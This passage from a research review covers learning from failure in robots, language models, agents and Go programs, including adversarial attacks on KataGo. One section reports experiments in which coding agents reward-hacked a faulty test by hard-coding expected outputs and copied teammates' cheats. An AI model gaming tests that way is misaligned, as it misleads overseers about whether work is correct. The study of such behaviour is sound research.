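The remaining approach keeps failed actions out of the policy altogether. In Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, a robot based on π0.5 has two action generators that share the same vision and language network. One learns from successes and the other from failures that the robot's own policy produced. Each generator turns random noise into a movement through a series of small changes. At every stage, the robot combines the two suggested changes:

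v = v_success − λ v_failure, where λ = α(1 − cos θ).

Here θ is the angle between the two suggestions, and α sets the overall strength. If the suggestions point in the same direction, λ is zero and the failure generator has no effect. This often happens early in a task, when the robot reaches for the object in both successful and failed attempts. If the suggestions are at right angles, λ is α, and if they are opposite, λ is 2α.

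Zheng and colleagues also used failures in a more traditional way. A motion planner corrected some of the failed attempts, and the success generator learned from the corrected versions. For comparison, they trained a single generator with the words "success" or "failure" in front of each instruction, much as in LEAF. The table gives success rates in simulation:

| Task | Successes only | With corrected failures | One labelled generator | Two generators |
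|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 71% | 77% | 72% | 85% |
| Lift a peg upright | 71% | 80% | 75% | 91% |
| Pull a cube to a target | 60% | 92% | 83% | 98% |
| Place a bowl and a spoon | 39% | 45% | 45% | 57% |
| Place a can and a banana | 39% | 56% | 55% | 71% |

The two generators did best on every task. The single labelled generator did no better than a policy trained on corrected failures but not the raw ones, and usually did worse. This agrees with LEAF's result for labels on whole attempts, which came from different tasks.

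Part of the gain comes from the corrections, but steering also helps without them. When the success generator learned only from ordinary successes, steering raised the success rate from 71% to 81% on the peg task and from 39% to 51% on the bowl and spoon. More failures helped, with diminishing returns. On the can and banana task, 750 failures raised success from 56% to 69%, and another 750 raised it to 71%.

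Steering raised a physical arm's success rate at picking up a yellow cube from 50% to 92% over 50 trials. Both figures come from the same trained network, with steering off or on, so differences in training cannot explain the gain. But the test involved only one simple task and five starting positions.

Corrected failures helped more than steering with unfamiliar objects or cluttered tables. A policy trained only on successes lifted an unfamiliar cylinder 15% of the time. Corrections raised this to 53%, and steering to 63%. Neither use of failures stopped the robots from repeating familiar movements. When the researchers changed the objects' starting positions in a set of longer tasks, the robot with steering succeeded only 8% of the time.

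Failures help most clearly when someone corrects them or when a separate generator learns from them. Recap's results suggest that they also help when a value function judges each action. The evidence for learning dynamics from failures is weaker, and labeling whole attempts worked poorly in both studies that tried it. That result may not hold for larger models and datasets. Zheng and colleagues point out that Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, uses a single generator that receives information about the quality of each trajectory.

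### Failures in memory

An AI agent can also learn from a failure without further training by keeping a record of it. The main part of LEAF tests general-purpose models that control a robot through software tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 50% of the set-ups on its first attempt and 87% within three attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 were 48% and 83%.

Some of this improvement would come from simply trying again, so Xie and colleagues used tasks that restart from the same scene to compare agents that kept their history with new agents that had no record of earlier attempts. Within three attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 86% of the tasks with its history and 62% without it. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 79% and 58%.

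The agents often detected a failure without identifying its cause. In one task, Opus 5.5 had to put blue cubes into a box with a transparent lid. The arm stopped about two centimetres too high. In one run, the agent concluded that it had touched the wall of the box, moved the cube slightly and tried again, so the cubes ended up on the lid. A new agent that was told about the lid tested its height with an empty gripper, pushed the lid off and put the cubes inside.

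On the tasks with hidden geometry or physics, telling the models the cause of a failure raised Opus 5.5's recovery rate from 43% to 93% and GPT-6 Astra's from 29% to 71%. Both models could usually carry out the repair once they knew what was wrong. This is direct evidence that causal knowledge makes these agents more robust, and that they often don't learn the cause from a failure alone.

Instructions to investigate also helped. Xie and colleagues told GPT-6.1 Sol to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements, recheck finished steps and change an important choice after each failure. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, while its first-attempt success rate rose only from 48% to 53%.

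### Task success and safety

These studies measure how well robots predict outcomes or complete tasks, but a robot can complete a task and still break something. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests safety more directly. In one simulated task, a robot arm has to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data included 1,286 failed runs and 1,714 safe ones.

From these runs, the researchers trained a classifier l that is negative when a situation z counts as a failure. A second network learned a safety value,

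V(z) = min{l(z), max over actions of V(z′)},

where z′ is the situation that the world model predicts next. V is the lowest level of safety the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on. If V falls to a set threshold, a safety filter replaces the robot's planned action with a safer one. Recap's value function estimates how soon a robot will finish, so a robot that knocked over a vase but finished quickly could still score well. In the safety filter, one bad moment is enough to make V negative.

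But V depends on the world model, and an optimistic world model can make a dangerous action look safe. Cao and Bansal's filter therefore compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. It uses recent errors to estimate how far off the next prediction might be, and takes the lowest V within that range. In a simulated driving test, a slippery area made a car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. An earlier filter, UNISafe, measured disagreement among several networks, but they all made similar wrong predictions and the car crashed. The new filter responded to the prediction errors and steered the car away in time.

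In the vase task, the new filter had the fewest safety violations under normal conditions. When the researchers delayed the camera images or altered the timing of the world model, UNISafe had fewer violations but often left the robot stuck. The researchers also tested the filters on a physical arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the next best one. A failure in this test meant the tomato missed the bin, so the test measured task success more than safety.

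All the filters learned from the same failed runs, so comparing them does not show what the failures contributed. But the classifier needed unsafe examples to learn where danger begins. The method has no formal safety guarantee, because its theorem limits how often prediction errors exceed the expected range, not how often the robot causes harm. The theorem also assumes that the robot's new runs resemble the calibration runs.

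Such a filter covers only the types of harm that people have labelled. Researchers can easily knock over a simulated vase more than a thousand times, but they cannot collect examples of injuries in the same way. They would have to simulate injuries, and errors in the simulator could make the filter overconfident too.

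## Language models trained on their wrong answers

Failures are much easier to collect from a language model than from a robot. A model can write thousands of answers to a mathematics problem, and a short program can compare each one with the known result. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers train the model on the results of these checks. This training usually makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely at the same time, so its success does not show what the wrong answers contributed.

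Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two effects. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the average reward on a problem x is

Σ π(y|x) over the right answers − Σ π(y|x) over the wrong answers,

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y. The researchers trained some copies of a model only to raise the first sum and others only to lower the second.

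### One step on three answers

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, the right answer with probability 0.3 and a third answer with probability 0.1. The model computes a score for each answer, and the probabilities are proportional to e^score. A unit step that penalises the wrong answer lowers its score by one minus its probability, or 0.4, and raises each of the other scores by that answer's probability, 0.3 for the right answer and 0.1 for the third. A unit step that rewards the right answer raises its score by 0.7 and lowers the wrong answer's score by 0.6 and the third answer's by 0.1.

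| | Wrong | Right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After penalising the wrong answer | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| After rewarding the right answer | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

Penalizing a wrong answer moves probability to all the other answers, including any correct ones, with most of it going to those that were already likely. Rewarding a correct answer takes probability from all the others, even those that are also correct. Rewards can also compound, since the solution a model happens to find first becomes the one it is most likely to find again.

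Rewards alone and penalties alone have different effects in practice because training uses only a few sampled answers per problem and makes several updates from each batch. If a step instead averaged over every answer the model might give, the two would have the same effect. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one, so raising one total lowers the other by the same amount. With the third answer wrong, for example, either method would change the three scores by −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03.

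### One try and 256 tries

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, with eight answers to each. They then measured how often at least one of k answers to a new problem was right. Which of two models scores higher can depend on k. For example, a model that always solves six problems in ten and never solves the other four scores 60% at any k. A model with a 50% chance of solving any problem on each try scores 50% with one try and 99.9% with ten.

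The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 1 try and with 256. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GRPO is a standard method that uses both rewards and penalties.

| Training | MATH, 1 / 256 | AIME 2025, 1 / 256 | AMC 2023, 1 / 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100 |
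| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Penalties, with rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

With one try, the model trained on penalties alone did nearly as well as the one trained with GRPO, although its training never reinforced a right answer. With 256 tries, the model trained on rewards alone did worse than the untrained model on all three tests. The model trained on penalties alone kept the untrained model's abilities but gained little. Its only gain at 256 tries was on AIME, where it solved 16 of the 30 problems (53.3%) and the untrained model solved 14 (46.7%).

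Results from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also suggest that penalties mainly bring out existing ability. The model can write out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, and it solved 94.5% of the MATH problems in one try when it did. Training with penalties raised its score without that reasoning to 94.0%, while training with rewards alone did not improve it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine existing knowledge and do not introduce entirely new behaviour. They also found that performance fell after hundreds of steps of training with penalties alone, but not when they added the weak rewards.

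Penalties alone worked less well on other models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison of rewards alone and penalties alone on three models. On a Qwen mathematics model, penalties alone matched a method that used both signals when the model had 32 tries per problem. On a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, either signal alone damaged reasoning. A general model, Qwen3-8B-Base, eventually produced garbled text under penalties alone, because the penalties kept moving probability away from likely words until irrelevant ones replaced them. Under rewards alone, the same model learned to guess the final answer without working it out. The mathematics model did best on held-out problems when rewards had half the weight of penalties.

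### Checks that can only reject

Outside mathematics, a check often catches some errors without proving that an answer is right. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a handful of tests may be wrong too. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that, of the programs written by Qwen3-4B that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on one set of programming problems, 24% on another and 65% on a third. Rewarding every program that passes would teach the model whatever errors the tests miss.

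Their method, NOPO, therefore penalises rejected answers and treats accepted ones as unknown. It has two safeguards against the drift into nonsense that Tang and colleagues saw. First, the penalty on an answer fades once that answer has become less likely than it was in the original model. Second, NOPO multiplies each penalty by the share of the model's 16 answers to the problem that passed the check. If four passed, each penalty is reduced to a quarter, and if none did, the model learns nothing from that problem.

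Averaged over five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics, NOPO raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within 16 tries from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO. The comparison changes with the number of tries. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the model's scores were:

| | 1 try | 16 tries | 512 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
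| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Xu and colleagues interpret the last column as evidence that the model can now solve problems it could not solve before. But they could find the right program among 512 only because they had the true labels. A developer with an incomplete check, the case the method is meant for, would often have to choose between several programs that all pass. Someone who needs a single answer would do better with GRPO here.

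### When almost every attempt fails

NOPO ignores problems on which every answer fails. GRPO also gets no signal when all the answers fail equally, because it scores each answer against the average of its group. Penalising wrong answers more might not help. Suppose one wrong answer has probability 0.6, another has 0.399, and the right answer has 0.001. Penalising the first raises the second to about 0.60 and leaves the right answer at 0.001.

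Lee and Fanti (2025), in *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems*, a blog post from Carnegie Mellon University, describe a method called BaNEL that looks for a pattern in the failures. It trains a separate model on failed attempts alone, much like the robot that had a separate generator for failures. Before the system spends an expensive test on a new attempt x, it computes the ratio

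p_original(x) / p_failures(x),

and discards the attempt if the ratio is below a threshold. An attempt that is four times as likely under the model of failures as under the original has a ratio of 0.25, so it probably repeats an old mistake. The system tests the remaining attempts, adds the new failures to its data and trains again.

In the main experiment, one small network had to find addition problems that another small network got wrong. At first, about 0.04% of the problems it produced succeeded. Lee and Fanti allowed 7,500 tests and removed every success from the training data. BaNEL still raised the success rate by a factor of 278 on average, to roughly 11%. It also improved a small language model's performance on most of a set of school mathematics questions that the model had almost never answered correctly.

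The method needs fewer tests but more computation. When the failure model was trained only a little, the method did no better than simpler ones that reward novelty. Wrong attempts must also have something in common that distinguishes them from right ones, because otherwise a model of past failures could only help to avoid exact repeats.

### A failed run as a success at something else

An agent that performs tasks with many steps, such as shopping or searching on the web, often does something useful before it fails. Hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains an agent on a failed run as if the outcome it reached had been its goal. For example, if an agent was supposed to reach one location but ended at another, it can learn from that run how to reach the second location.

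*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) reuses a language agent's failed runs by pairing them with requests they do satisfy. In one example, an agent compares seven suppliers, but the purchase fails because the best offer is just above the price limit. The comparison was sound, so the run can serve as an answer to a request for a comparison. AgentHER first discards runs with serious errors, such as invented observations. One language model then lists what each remaining run achieved and writes a request that it would satisfy, and a different model checks the match. Human reviewers judged 97% of a sample of accepted pairs valid.

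Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on WebArena, a set of realistic web tasks, and trained several models on them. The success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on new tasks were:

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Failed runs with their original goals | 13.9% |
| The same, with a note that the attempt failed | 14.5% |
| AgentHER with random goals | 20.4% |
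| AgentHER with checked goals | 26.5% |

The note added almost nothing, which matches the poor results from labelling whole attempts in the robot studies. Correct goals helped far more. But even training with random goals beat training on successes alone, so part of AgentHER's advantage must come from something else, such as the larger amount of data. Runs cut short by a technical error helped least because they had achieved little to relabel.

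Relabelling preserves what happened, so it teaches the model which actions lead to which outcomes, but not why it missed the original goal. An agent trained on the supplier example gets better at comparing prices, but the new label removes any sign that the agent should have looked for an eighth supplier.

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets the model rewrite the run itself. Its system, ECHO, keeps the rewritten runs in memory and leaves the network unchanged. In a maze described in text, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but had seen a grey star on the way. ECHO wrote down a short route to the star that later attempts could use. Its average reward was 80% higher than an ordinary agent's and 42% higher than the next best method's. Agents that followed 40 of these invented routes reached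 the goal in 34 cases, and only two of the six failures were due to impossible steps.

ECHO was less useful in a simulated office, where an agent had to find out which colleagues held a piece of information. The agent using ECHO needed fewer messages than the ordinary agent, but one using another memory method answered more accurately. In both tests the environment stayed the same while the requests changed. Richens and colleagues proved that adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments, so these results cover only the easier case.

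### Trying what the expert did not do

The methods described so far need something to score or relabel a run. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta and Ohio State University, uses only the consequences of the agent's actions. At each step of an expert demonstration, the agent proposes several actions that the expert did not take, carries them out, and records what happens. On a travel site, for example, it might enter an invalid date and get an error message.

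The researchers train on these records in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the agent learns to predict the result s′ of action a in situation s by minimising

−Σ log p(s′|s, a),

and then learns to imitate the expert as usual. In self-reflection, the agent compares the results of its own action and the expert's, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it might explain that a red shirt matches the requested colour but costs more than the customer's limit.

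Because the agent picks the actions itself, the records come closer to Pearl's P(s′|do(a)) than demonstrations do. They also include several actions for each situation, with their different results. Robot world models lacked such data, which let them predict results without using the action.

Both methods beat plain imitation with all three models on all eight sets of tasks. The success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on some of them were:

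| Task | Imitation | With prediction of results | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Realistic websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

On WebShop, the method outperformed imitation learning on the full set of demonstrations while using an eighth of them. Models first trained with it also performed better after later reinforcement learning.

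Two comparisons help to show where the gain comes from. When the agent wrote explanations without seeing what its alternatives led to, success on WebShop fell to 25.0%, well below plain imitation. Using the same alternative actions only as examples of what not to prefer raised success to 53.1%, but training then became unstable and collapsed. Seeing the results therefore helped the agent more than making up reasons without them or only marking the actions as worse. This is some of the best evidence for the claim that experiments cure the brittleness of imitation.

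In each experiment, though, the agent leaves the expert's path for only one action and records the next situation. It gets little of the practice that DAgger provides in recovering from a series of its own mistakes. The explanations also assume that the expert's choice was better, but Zhang and colleagues found that large sets of alternatives sometimes included actions that would have worked equally well.

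### Right for the wrong reasons

A score for an outcome does not identify the belief that led to it. Qwen3-8B-Base earned rewards for guesses, and some of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. Chang (2026) argues in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that such rewards strengthen a false causal model as long as its answers are right. In one example, packages in a warehouse fall from red shelves 70% of the time because of activity at the loading dock beside them. Packages fall from a red shelf far from the dock only 10% of the time.

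Chang proposes to penalise the error in the causal prediction separately from the outcome. His "epistemic regret" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, here between what the agent predicts for an intervention and what then happens. For the shelf, it is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) ≈ 1.03.

An agent can therefore complete its task and still have high epistemic regret. Training would minimise the sum of the ordinary loss, a multiple of this regret, and a term that keeps the causal graph consistent.

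According to one of Chang's theorems, an agent trained in this way cannot settle on a wrong causal model, because its loss stays above zero. That conclusion is too strong, because a loss above zero does not guarantee that training will find a way to reduce it. The agent also has to run an experiment that exposes the error. An agent that put red shelves only beside the dock could see about as many falls as it had predicted.

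The paper's experiments do not test this kind of training. Chang gave language models 1,360 written cases in which a correlation suggests a causal claim that does not hold. GPT-5.2 accepted the false claim in 3.7% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9%. Since the correct answer was always "no", a model that rejected every claim would have scored perfectly. Chang then challenged the models on the cases they had got wrong:

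| | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after being told the specific error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 77.6% |

The specific feedback came from the benchmark's answer key, and some of its answers are disputable. The networks did not change. The result still agrees with the robot tests in LEAF, where agents recovered far more often once someone told them the cause of a failure. Neither shows how a system would get such feedback when nobody has the answer.

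### Rejected cheats that other agents copy

A model can also learn to repeat a failure from a record of it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents wrote programs. Each program had one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the test's expected output. The instructions forbade cheating. With one model, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

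Other agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Of those that found a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that found only honest work. Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the code, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record, 59 (34%) still cheated.

The odds of an agent copying a cheat were about 22 times as high when the record marked it as accepted as when the record marked it as rejected, reversed an earlier acceptance or gave no label. But even a rejected cheat contained working code for a test that no honest program could pass, so agents could still learn from it how to cheat.

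Warnings that gave the reason worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second message. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

The networks in these experiments were fixed, so the agents copied what they were shown and did not learn through training. The result therefore applies most directly to systems like ECHO, which keep past attempts in memory. It also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Among agents that did cheat, the cheating could carry over to a new task. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.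 When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the cheating rate was 39%.

### New problems and new situations

Most of the gains in these studies are in test accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on others of the same general kind, some of them harder. The results show that the model did not just memorise its training problems, but not how well it performs when conditions change.

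Xu and colleagues come closer to such a test. They trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests and tested it on three other collections of programming problems, with 16 tries per problem. With GRPO, the model averaged 23.3%, slightly below the original model's 23.7%, so its earlier gains disappeared. With NOPO, it averaged 29.5%. Penalties transferred better than the usual mixture here, although the new problems still required short programs. Ding reports wider transfer. A model trained with AgentHER on web tasks scored 9.5 percentage points higher on a test of software tools than one trained only on successful web runs.

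Early Experience provides the most direct comparison, because Zhang and colleagues tested the same trained models on familiar and unfamiliar versions of three tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Imitation | With prediction of results | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, familiar | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Household tasks, unfamiliar | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Software tools, familiar | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
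| Software tools, unfamiliar | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Search questions, familiar | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Search questions, unfamiliar | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

On the household tasks, the agent that had learned to predict results was clearly more robust than imitation, losing 8 points in unfamiliar conditions compared with 17. With a smaller Llama model, though, it lost 6 points and imitation lost 4. Most of its advantage also disappeared on the unfamiliar tool tasks, which removed functions or left out information that the agent needed. The unfamiliar search questions were easier than the familiar ones, so they are a weak test of robustness. Both methods scored higher than imitation in every unfamiliar test with all three models, but they did not consistently lose less when conditions changed.

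None of these comparisons includes an opponent, who could find failures that an accuracy test would miss. The addition network that Lee and Fanti attacked answered about 99.96% of ordinary questions correctly. Using BaNEL, they found that it tended to fail when a number began with a zero, which never happened in its training data, and when a sum required carrying digits. They then wrote a simple rule for generating questions based on these patterns, and the network got nearly every question it produced wrong.

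## Superhuman Go programs that lose to strange play

The addition network that Lee and Fanti attacked was small and had never practised against an opponent. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, is a stronger test of the idea that acting and failing make a system robust. It learned by playing against itself rather than by copying experts, so it chose the moves it learned from, and every game gave it both a win and a loss to learn from. Its software also contains the exact rules, so it can calculate exactly which position any sequence of moves leads to. If these advantages were enough, KataGo should be very hard to exploit.

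In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills all of them captures the group. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe.

KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses both to explore possible continuations, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. During training, the network learns to predict which moves the search ranked highest and who won the game.

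### An opponent trained against one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy, a strategy for making one particular system fail, against the Go program KataGo. The adversary began with random play and practised against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and then stronger ones. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

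One adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass. It then passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules KataGo got no points for the territory that contained those stones. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

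The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a deeper weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is well above the level of the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being better at Go.

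People can learn the strategy too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the strategy to beat the programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

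### The group that closes on itself

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside, leaving them in a ring with enemy stones on both sides. KataGo has many chances to save the ring. But for most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

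The most detailed explanation comes from KataGo's developer, David Wu, writing as lightvector in the forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go*. He thinks the network learned something like walking along a group in every direction and adding up liberties and eyes until the group ends. A large ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a ring has six liberties and the stones around it have eight. The ring loses a simple race to capture, but if the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets twelve against eight and rates the ring as safe.

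Wu estimates that this shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he adds that a correct method would probably be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity, which isn't worthwhile when large rings are so rare. He calls his account an oversimplification. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two boards that differed by one stone, which completed the ring on one of them. The clearest differences were in a few channels of one layer, and later training against the attack changed the same channels. This suggests where the error arises, but it doesn't show what the network is counting.

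If Wu is right, the network has a form of causal confusion, because the total it calculates usually accompanies a group's survival but does not determine it. Self-play did not correct the error, probably because both sides used the same network. A player that rates the ring as safe rarely attacks it, so the games that would have exposed the mistake hardly ever took place. Searching with the exact rules did not fully correct the error either, because the search uses the network to choose which continuations to examine and to evaluate the positions where it stops.

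*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses small card games to show how much self-play depends on the situations it reaches. When players first had to complete a long navigation task, ordinary self-play learned nothing useful in one of the games. Starting some rounds from chosen positions let the players keep improving. But in a game built as a counterexample, starting every round that way made the players easier to exploit.

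### Three attempted cures

KataGo's developers tried a similar remedy, a form of adversarial training, which means training a system on attacks that make it fail. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

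Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows how often the adversaries won, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets:

| Defence | Attacks already known | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% (4,096) | – |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096); 91% (512) |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536) |
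| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | a few percent | 42% (65,536); 81% (512) |
| Different network architecture | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The 91% comes from a non-ring attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from capturing a stone in return. The network makes this mistake even though one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and of the newest ring attack to the training positions in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attack, which beat the May 2024 version in most games even at 65,536 visits.

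For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were against itself. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary at 256 visits. But the ninth adversary, trained after KataGo's last round, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much computation as the defended KataGo. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the defence made some attacks much harder.

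Tseng and colleagues used the new architecture to test another explanation, that KataGo's convolutional network might struggle to follow long loops because it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits. It lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it, and a few to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, had suspected convolutional networks but withdrew the idea after this result, and now suspects that the attacks delay the collapse until it lies too many moves ahead for the network to detect.

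Most of the reliable new attacks still used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. People find all of them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against another. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defences need to generalise better from each example and that training needs more varied attacks. They think a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

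The comparison with people somewhat supports the case for causal understanding. Someone who understands that each liberty counts only once can apply this to a ring of any shape. But KataGo's mistake with the forbidden move shows that a network can receive the relevant fact as an input and still fail to use it. Researchers could train a network to output the true number of liberties of every group, which an ordinary program can count exactly, and then train a new adversary against it. If ring attacks stopped working but other attacks still succeeded, the right concept would have fixed one weakness without making the program robust in general.

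### Where the matter stands in 2026

No Go program appears to have withstood a strong new adversary trained against it in any test published since 2024. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) announces experimental support for training transformers. An earlier release added an optional memory that helps with blind spots during analysis. If a user plays through a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, KataGo is then more likely to find that move from the earlier position. Neither release mentions a fix for ring attacks, but the developers publish new networks separately, and these may have improved.

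In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He won the second game by simplifying the opening and protecting his lead, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The match is therefore weak evidence about whether KataGo still misjudges rings.

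Researchers working on other games have looked for better adversaries to train against. In games where players can gain by cooperating, an adversary may hurt its partner by ruining the game for both, which reveals no weakness in the partner. Go does not have this problem, because one player's loss is always the other's gain. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses the problem by requiring adversaries to act in a way that could make sense for a player pursuing its own interests. Training against these adversaries produced more robust players in small test games.

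### Systems that gain from shocks

Despite the failed defences, Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that AI safety needs more learning from failure, continued throughout a system's use. They borrow Nassim Taleb's term "antifragile" for systems that improve after a shock, whereas robust systems withstand it and resilient ones recover from it. They recommend regular stress tests in simulation, outside testers, shared records of failures, and benchmarks that change as attackers learn.

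Their definition uses regret. Δ(t) is the real-world regret of the policy that looks best according to what developers believe at time t. The system is antifragile if the average regret,

R(T) = (1/T) Σ Δ(t), summed from t = 1 to T,

falls as T increases, and fragile if it rises. (This leaves out a second average, over the steps by which developers improve a policy between updates.)

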